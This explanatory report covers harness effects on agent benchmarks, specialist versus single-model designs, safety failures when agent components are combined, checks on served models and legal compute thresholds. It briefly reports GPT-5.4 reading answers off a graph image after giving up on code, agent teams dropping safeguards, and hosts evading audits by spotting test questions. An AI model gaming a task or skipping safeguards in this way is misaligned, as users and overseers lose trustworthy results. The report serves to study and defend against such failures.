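Harnesses differed more in cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

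Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found a much larger harness effect on 39 tasks that involve reproducing published results. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a harness designed for such tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent. Judging by the logs, GPT-5.4 seems poorly matched to CORE-Agent. It tried to read answers off a picture of a graph in 56% of its runs there and 1% of its Codex runs, often after giving up on the original code.

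| Study | Same model, different harnesses | Same harness, different models |
|---|---|---|
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 4.9 points between best and worst of five | 16.8 points between best and worst of twelve |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | 13% of outcomes change | 26% of outcomes change |
| Hu and colleagues, public leaderboard | Up to 19.4 points | 22.8 points among Claude models |
| Nadgir and colleagues | 43.6 points for GPT-5.4 | 48.7 points in CORE-Agent, 2.5 in OpenCode |

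A buyer should expect the choice between well-made harnesses to make little difference to most strong models' accuracy, but should test for the occasional bad match. The model maker's own harness isn't always the safe choice. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that, compared with a neutral harness, DeepSeek's model did 4.4 points better in its maker's harness, while GLM did 6.8 points worse in its maker's.

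Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, divided the variation in scores instead of a single gain. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and wrote each score as

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun difference

The interaction is what a particular pairing adds or loses beyond the separate effects of its model and harness. Squaring each term and adding it up over all the runs gives its share of the variation. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. In the company's example, the same method gives the model 71%, the harness 26% and the interaction 3%. These shares depend on which models and harnesses are compared. Adding a very weak model would raise the model's share even if the harnesses stayed the same.

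### Whether better models need less harness

OpenHands raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by less than half as many points as it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude 4 Sonnet had fewer failures to fix, but that explains only part of the difference, because OpenHands fixed 16% of its failures compared with 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) switched off parts of one harness and measured the effect on three sizes of Nemotron-3 model. A written plan that the model saw at every step raised the success of the 30-billion-parameter model by 11.6 points. With the plan, 28% of its runs ended before it had edited anything, compared with 69% without it. For the 550-billion-parameter model, the plan lowered success by 2 points but cut the cost by about 30%. Ready-made file tools raised the small model's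 success by 15 points, but the large model did 3.6 points better with only a command line, at less than half the cost.

Other components compensate for a limit that a stronger model may still have, such as a small context window. With a 32,000-token window, compressing old text added 35.7 points on average, because most runs would otherwise have run out of context, while with a 128,000-token window it added 2.7 points.

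On harder jobs the trend can reverse. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, in which an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode, with gains of 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Weaker models couldn't make use of its extra features. The gains from a harness therefore shrink on jobs the model has nearly mastered but can grow on jobs that only a strong model can begin.

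Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and measured the change in Qwen3.7-Max's score. File tools raised it by 4.6 points and specialised sub-agents by 5.9, while compressing old text lowered it by 4.9. The full harness, which included compression, raised the score by 7.4 points, so the parts' separate effects were a poor guide to their combined effect.

A harness may also contain another model's ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini. With the best harness, it outscored GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four benchmarks. Averaging over orders would credit this gain to the harness rather than to the model that wrote it.

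### Three discoveries without a control

Researchers can rerun a benchmark with a component removed, but a discovery usually happens only once. Three results from autumn 2026 came from very different systems, and none had a matching run with a component removed.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence for the ability of the model itself, since people had little chance to steer it. Still, one prompt can start many parallel attempts that outsiders never see. Token costs are a clue to how many. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, which Mowshowitz published in August, quotes OpenAI's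 estimate that the tokens for ten earlier solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 a problem, enough for a long run or several shorter ones, though the estimate may leave out failed attempts.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes two number theory papers by Cogentic, a team of agents from Google DeepMind. The papers prove one case of a set of 1984 predictions about number systems in which numbers can factor in more than one way. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), Cogentic and a second agent system ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. A proof checker confirmed the main theorems, but that doesn't show how much the model, the agent systems and Pagano each contributed.

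A week earlier, Google had posted six papers that Cogentic produced without any mathematician (杨, 2026, *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*). Cogentic can evidently do new mathematics unaided, but those problems were different, so the comparison can't show what Pagano added. To measure that, Google would have to run Cogentic on the same problem without Pagano, and Gemini 4 alone with as many tokens as the team used.

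In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. That is nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or over two years of work for one agent. A database is easy to divide among agents, so their number probably explains the speed of the search more than the insight.

People disagree about how much humans contributed to the discovery. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train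 Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. A complete log of the prompts, human messages and abandoned leads would help show how much people contributed, more than another benchmark score would.

### How ability moves into the weights

The component responsible for an ability can also change over time. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one by training a student model to imitate them. The student wrote its own answers, and DeepSeek adjusted its weights to bring its probability for each token closer to the specialist's. The finished model needs no router to choose among the specialists, because their abilities share one set of weights.

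A user can't remove the mathematics specialist from V4 to see what it contributed. Only DeepSeek could find out, by training another version without it.

The same thing can happen to a harness. Suppose the company in the opening example trains its new model on successful runs from the new harness, and the model then scores 78% in the old harness and 80% in the new one. Averaging over the two orders now attributes 34 points to the model and 6 to the harness, even though the new harness helped produce the training data.

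This transfer has limits. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's runs lost up to 29 points when run on another. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a more basic reason a harness may remain useful. A model that can carry out every step of a search may be too small to represent the whole search, so a student of the same size can't always reproduce what the model and harness do together. A larger student, or one that writes out more reasoning steps, might manage it.

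### Specialists or a single model

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) expects large general models to become coordinators that pass detailed work to many specialists. Drexler argues that knowledge has a small general core and a vast number of specialised branches, that storing all of it in one model would be wasteful, and that specialists are easier to update separately. Drexler says the industry is already reorganising this way, but the examples come from a summary written by Claude, which a footnote says not to cite as fact.

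Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, propose "judges" that measure what each model does well and routers that use those measurements. They argue that no single model can be best at everything, and that repairing a specialist is safer because the repair can't damage unrelated abilities. They also hope small developers would find customers without building a general model. Many of them work at Martian, a company that sells model routing. Their case relies partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a large group of independent judges is almost always right. But language models' errors are far from independent (the nine judges described earlier were worth only two independent votes), so the theorem supports their case less than they suggest.

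NVIDIA researchers make the narrower argument in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that agents spend much of their time on repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form or writing a tool call, which a small model can do at a fraction of the price. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents with complementary skills. The paper presents this as a possibility to prepare for, a weaker claim than Drexler's.

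Richard Sutton, a co-author of the 1999 paper on options, made the best-known opposing argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that used more computation eventually beat methods that relied on researchers' own understanding of the problem. On this view, a division of labour that people design by hand will lose to one that a model learns. But Sutton's general methods are search and learning, so his argument doesn't count against sampling many answers or training an orchestrator.

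Laboratories have often combined separate functions in one model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined quick answers and long reasoning in February 2025, and OpenAI said when it launched GPT-5 that it planned to merge the models behind the router. But Alibaba, which had combined the same two modes in Qwen3, returned to separate models within months to improve the quality of each.

### The price of a hundred specialists

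Drexler calculates that the compute for one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each. This follows from the 6 × N × D rule if the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the model. At 20 tokens per parameter:

one large model: 6 × (500 billion) × (10 trillion) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

one small model: 6 × (50 billion) × (1 trillion) = 3 × 10²³ operations

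The arithmetic is right. The hundred specialists would have 5 trillion parameters in all, ten times as many as the large model. But the result depends heavily on the assumption of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now train small models on far more than that, because a small model trained for longer still takes little compute to run. If every model trained on the same 10 trillion tokens, the budget would be enough to train only ten specialists.

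The tenfold capacity is also a maximum. Each specialist has to learn grammar, common facts and basic reasoning, so many of the 5 trillion parameters would hold a hundred copies of the same information. If the specialists don't share training text, they need 100 trillion tokens in total, or a trillion each, and many specialised fields don't have that much text.

Drexler's total also leaves out the coordinator. If the coordinator is another 500-billion-parameter model, the total doubles. Equal compute also doesn't mean equal ability, since a hard problem may need a large model's reasoning at every step, not just when delegating tasks.

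Sparse models weaken the argument further. Drexler is right that a mixture of experts reduces compute by a constant factor and doesn't change how compute grows, but that factor can be large. Kimi K3 stores about 27 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, so a single model can already exceed Drexler's tenfold gain in capacity. The specialists could be sparse too, but that would also multiply the memory needed to serve them.

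Drexler expects experts in many fields to adapt existing models rather than train specialists from scratch, but leaves the saving out of the calculation, although it would strengthen the essay's case. If a developer trains one 50-billion-parameter model and adapts copies of it, using 5% of the original compute for each, the same budget is enough for nearly 2,000 specialists. This is probably the least compute-intensive route to the future the essay describes.

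This route also makes the specialists easiest to distil back into one model, as DeepSeek did. Specialists may therefore be more common in training than in finished products. Tools are harder to build into a model, because weights alone can't contain tomorrow's prices or run a program on a customer's machine.

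## Verifying the assembled system

An assembled system can be unsafe even when every specialist, tool and skill in it passes its tests. Suppose an office assistant has a rule that members of a finance group may use any bank account stored in its memory. At first, Bob is outside the group and the memory holds no accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores the company's account. Either update alone is harmless and would pass a test, but together they give Bob access to the company's money.

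The example is adapted from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs, with no attacker involved, in a harness that updates its own memory, prompts, skills and tools. They kept a pair of updates only if the agent stayed safe and useful with neither update and with each one alone. Adding both then caused a safety violation in 22 of 157 pairs on a banking benchmark, 2 of 11 on a second benchmark and 19 of 1,243 on a third. The third covered a much broader range of combinations, so its rate of 1.5% is probably the best guide to the risk of combining two arbitrary updates. Testing every pair would still miss some failures. Among sets of three updates in which every pair was safe, all three together failed in 15 of 138 cases on the first benchmark and 3 of 578 on the third.

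### When safe parts make a safe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, using a simple model in which rules list the abilities that combine to produce another. For example, reading customer records and sending email together make it possible to leak the records, so two agents that each have a different one of these abilities can leak the records together, though neither could alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, and has a provisional patent on the paper's methods.

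Given a complete list of such rules, a program can quickly work out everything a set of abilities makes possible. Writing the list is harder, because nobody knows every harmful combination in advance. The model also wrongly implies that removing a part from a safe system always leaves it safe. Removing a part that restrains the others, such as a permission check, can make the system unsafe.

Safety can carry over from the parts to the whole system if each part has a contract that states what it needs from the others and what it guarantees in return. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit if a policy service supplies valid authorisation. If the service always does, the guarantee holds for the two together. *ScenicProver* (2025) extends contracts to systems with learned parts by estimating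 the probability that a contract holds. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general framework for verifying arbitrary teams of agents this way.

If contracts hold only most of the time, the cautious way to combine them is to add the risks, as *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) does. If a system has five parts that each break their contract in 1% of runs, at least one contract is broken in at most 5% of runs, however the failures are related. Multiplying the risks is less safe because it assumes the failures are independent. Two safety checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that AI components, such as model judges, often fail together.

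Teams of agents may also behave less ethically than single agents. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) had both build a news recommender. Single agents combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model in 37 of 50 runs, almost always without explicit safeguards. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such studies don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. People can also misuse a combination of models by asking each one for help that is acceptable on its own.

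### How many configurations there are

Suppose a system loads any three of 50 skills and runs on any of four models. The number of configurations is

(50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6) × 4 = 19,600 × 4 = 78,400

This leaves out different versions of the skills, the contents of memory and the order in which the model opens things.

If 300 tests drawn at random from ordinary use all pass, the failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 100,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

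Random tests can also easily miss a particular bad combination. If two skills conflict, 192 of the 78,400 configurations contain both, and 300 random configurations have only a 52% chance of including one of them. If the fault needs three particular skills, the chance is 1.5%. Choosing configurations deliberately works better, since 417 sets of three skills can cover all 1,225 pairs, and running each set on all four models takes 1,668 tests. Most sets of three would remain untested, and passing a test once is weak evidence that a configuration won't fail occasionally.

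### A procedure, and what each step misses

Take a shop's refund assistant, which has a model router, two models, a policy database and a tool that sends refunds.

1. Record every version and route. Gravara and colleagues define a system's configuration as a complete assignment of models and parameter values, and point out that changing any one of them can shift its performance. The log should therefore name the model that answered, which after a fallback isn't the one requested, and the versions of every prompt, skill and tool. It will miss changes that a hosting company makes without telling anyone.

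2. State what each part may receive, return and touch, and enforce those limits in code. The refund tool might receive an order number and an amount, return a receipt, and touch only one payment account. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 496 places where open-source agent systems call a model. In 48% of them, the output went on to control the program or run as code. The program can rely on a property of that output only if it checks for it. Limits don't prevent harm within them, such as a fraudulent refund of a permitted amount.

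3. Test each part against its stated limits. This misses any fault that depends on another part, as with Bob and the bank account.

4. Test each handover by feeding one part's real outputs, including awkward ones, into the next. The database might give an amount in cents that the refund tool reads as dollars. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which draws on 150 production incidents, argues that monitoring components separately can't deal with failures at their boundaries. Tests of single handovers miss faults that involve three or more parts.

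5. Test the whole system in a sandbox, set up exactly as it will run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends many rounds of interaction, because some failures between agents take time to build up. This step misses rare cases and anything the sandbox lacks, such as an angry customer who keeps changing the story.

6. Sample the rare routes on purpose. If 1% of requests go to the second model, 300 random tests will include about three of them. Suppose the main route fails 0.2% of the time and the rare one 20%. Half of all failures then come from 1% of the traffic. A tester can send 300 requests down the rare route and give the result a weight of 1% in the overall rate. Requests forced down a route may differ from those that normally take it, and nobody can sample a route they don't know exists.

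7. Repeat the tests when any part changes. Contracts help to decide where to start. If a payment provider changes its access policy, for example, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests tracing which contracts depend on that policy. Even so, a full repeat is seldom affordable. In a harness with 20 memories, 20 prompts or skills, and 20 tools, one new memory creates 440 new combinations of items from different components.

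A harmful combination can also stay dormant through all these tests until a later request activates both parts. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a map of risky combinations and, if the current run has activated one, checks actions before they take effect. It reduced the rate of joint failures to 1.27% or less on all three benchmarks while checking only 20% to 34% of actions.

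### Whether the served model is the tested one

A model can perform badly because of how it is served, even on its developer's own servers. In August 2025, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Users whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again, so the problem was concentrated among some users. The company's evaluations did not detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a log of model names would not have revealed it either.

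Models with downloadable weights run on many companies' servers, which makes such problems more likely. Moonshot found large differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its Kimi models, and some of these differences came from wrong settings. For example, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Kimi K2 needed an updated template for formatting conversations before it could call tools properly.

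Moonshot's response was the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes its six checks. The first confirms that the host enforces the right settings. The other five test reading text in images, image preprocessing, long mathematical answers, tool calls and a full coding task. Long answers expose faults in memory handling and number compression that short ones do not reveal. All six checks take about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. They are good for catching honest mistakes, but a dishonest host could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the ways to evade an audit.

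Some sellers appear to substitute other models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A failed fingerprint test is strong evidence, but not proof, of a different model, and a pass doesn't show which model the reseller will serve later.

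A seller who substitutes a cheaper model in only a tenth of cases is harder to catch. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the advertised model locally and scores how unlikely that model is to give each of the seller's answers. An honest seller's settings shift all the scores, so the method first adjusts for a common shift, then counts the answers that still score as very unlikely. With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups, and wrongly flagged honest sellers at most 6.9% of the time. In one setup, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model served by its own developer, it never caught a 10% substitution. An adapted version of the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) caught none in the setups where the two methods were compared. The API-TAIL method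 needs the advertised model's weights, so a customer can't use it to check Claude or GPT.

Even the right model with the right settings can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports sending one prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a sparse Qwen3 model set to always choose the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

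The answers differed because the number of other requests the server was handling varied. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 from left to right, but 0.1 if the last two numbers cancel first. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. With routines that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a case in which a server's output fell by up to 52%.

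In sparse models, the order in which each layer adds up its experts' outputs can also matter. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, took DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which runs six routed experts per token, and tried all 720 orders of adding their outputs at one layer. With less precise arithmetic than the model normally uses, these orders gave 360 distinct cases. For a Chinese prompt about a friend who phoned yesterday, 202 of the cases led to a story about layoffs, 113 to one about hiring and 45 to something else. With the model's normal precision, the order made no difference in the cases Zhu tested. The experiment therefore shows that rounding can change what a model writes, but it does not measure how often this happens on real servers.

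It is unclear whether sparse models are generally less stable than dense ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) first reported four different answers from a sparse model and two from a dense one when the batch varied. Five repeats of the comparison produced only two answers from the sparse model and one from the dense one. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating with whole numbers, so that the gates pick the same experts on every machine tested. Operators who must be able to replay a run exactly need a method like this. For others, it is easier to repeat important tests several times at quiet and busy hours.

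### Which part failed

Even a complete record of a failed run often doesn't show which agent caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When dataset from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive error in each record, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Language models then tried to find it from the records. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* reported a large improvement, finding the right step in 47% of the records from automatically generated teams and 29% of those from hand-built ones.

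*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) recommends looking for faults both step by step and across the whole run. Checking each step locates faults such as a broken tool call, but misses waste spread over the run. Judging the run as a whole finds that waste but doesn't locate its cause. An engineer can test a suspected step by correcting its output, rerunning everything after it, and comparing the result with several reruns of the original step.

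A system can fail even when no single agent is at fault. For example, two agents might each check the same budget, correctly see $600 left, and spend $500. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a formal condition for such failures. In its experiments, changing how the models ran didn't remove these failures, but giving the system the missing shared information did. In the budget example, a shared ledger that reserves money before an agent spends it would work better than a more careful agent.

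### Checking the result instead

For some tasks, users can check the result without considering how the system produced it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is the clearest case. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the host substituted another model or which agent wrote which line.

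The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. If someone accidentally defines a kind of number that can't exist, any statement about all such numbers is true but useless. A mathematician still has to read the theorem's statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

Software tests can miss defects because they try only some inputs. A bounded model checker considers every possible behaviour of a program up to a set limit, such as a number of loop repetitions. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), agents decide what to check and how to divide the code, and the model checker then runs the checks. This combination found confirmed defects in heavily tested code, including real device drivers. The checker can still miss a defect that appears only beyond the limit.

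A market forecast, a medical opinion or a hiring recommendation can't be checked the way a proof can. An operator can check the facts and calculations in such an answer, and later compare a forecast with what happened, but a person or a model judge has to assess the judgment itself, and a model judge may share the system's mistakes. Checking a proof also won't show whether an agent emailed a confidential file, so the system still needs limits on tool calls.

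### Whether specialised parts are easier to inspect

*Orchestrating Intelligence* argues that specialised components with defined interfaces make AI more legible, so that people can isolate, monitor and constrain dangerous abilities. The argument has some merit. For example, a program can block an excessive refund because the request passes through a tool call with a readable amount. Mars similarly argues that explicit routing decisions make it possible to detect requests sent to the wrong specialist.

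Quirke and colleagues add that a specialist needs far fewer tests than a generalist because it handles a narrower range of inputs. If a generalist needs 20,000 tests and each of 20 specialists needs 500, the specialists need only 10,000 between them. But if every specialist can pass work to every other, there are 190 pairs, and 100 tests for each pair bring the total to 29,000. If the specialists communicate only with an orchestrator, there are 20 connections, and 100 tests for each bring the total to 12,000. The reduction in tests therefore depends on keeping connections few. Even with an orchestrator, one specialist's error can still reach another through it.

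The Who&When results count against the stronger form of the claim. Those agents worked in readable text, and the best method still attributed the failure to the wrong agent nearly half the time. Readable messages show what one component sent another, but not whether the content was true or how the receiver will use it. Drexler acknowledges that new combinations of safe modules can create new risks.

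In the same essay, Drexler also predicts that models will stop exchanging text and instead pass each other internal vectors, the long lists of numbers they use to process text. He expects this to become practical as costs fall. It would remove much of the legibility he promises, because a reviewer can't read a list of 7,168 numbers and see that a condition is missing. Checks on the final result and on tool calls would still work. An operator who wants to inspect handovers should keep them in text or a fixed data format, even if vectors are faster.

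### What the law evaluates

The European Union's AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and it presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but not the compute that the finished model uses to answer requests, so running 300 sub-agents does not increase it.

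Legal duties for AI systems depend mostly on their use. Under rules the EU is phasing in, the provider of a system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, must assess the assembled system and reassess it after a substantial modification. This is closer to the procedure described here, but an assistant with no high-risk use doesn't need that assessment, however many agents it has.

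US state law focuses mainly on the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold. A harness or a skill library doesn't count towards the threshold, though either can change what a model can do.

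The number of operations used to train a mixture of experts depends on its active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on at least 29 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold before any later training. Counting all 1.6 trillion stored parameters instead would give about 3 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds.

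Dividing the same compute among several models also changes whether the EU presumes systemic risk. It would presume that Drexler's 500-billion-parameter model, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, poses such a risk, but it would not presume this of any of the hundred specialists, at 3 × 10²³ each, even if one company ran them all as a single product. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and may consider, among other factors, which tools the model can use.
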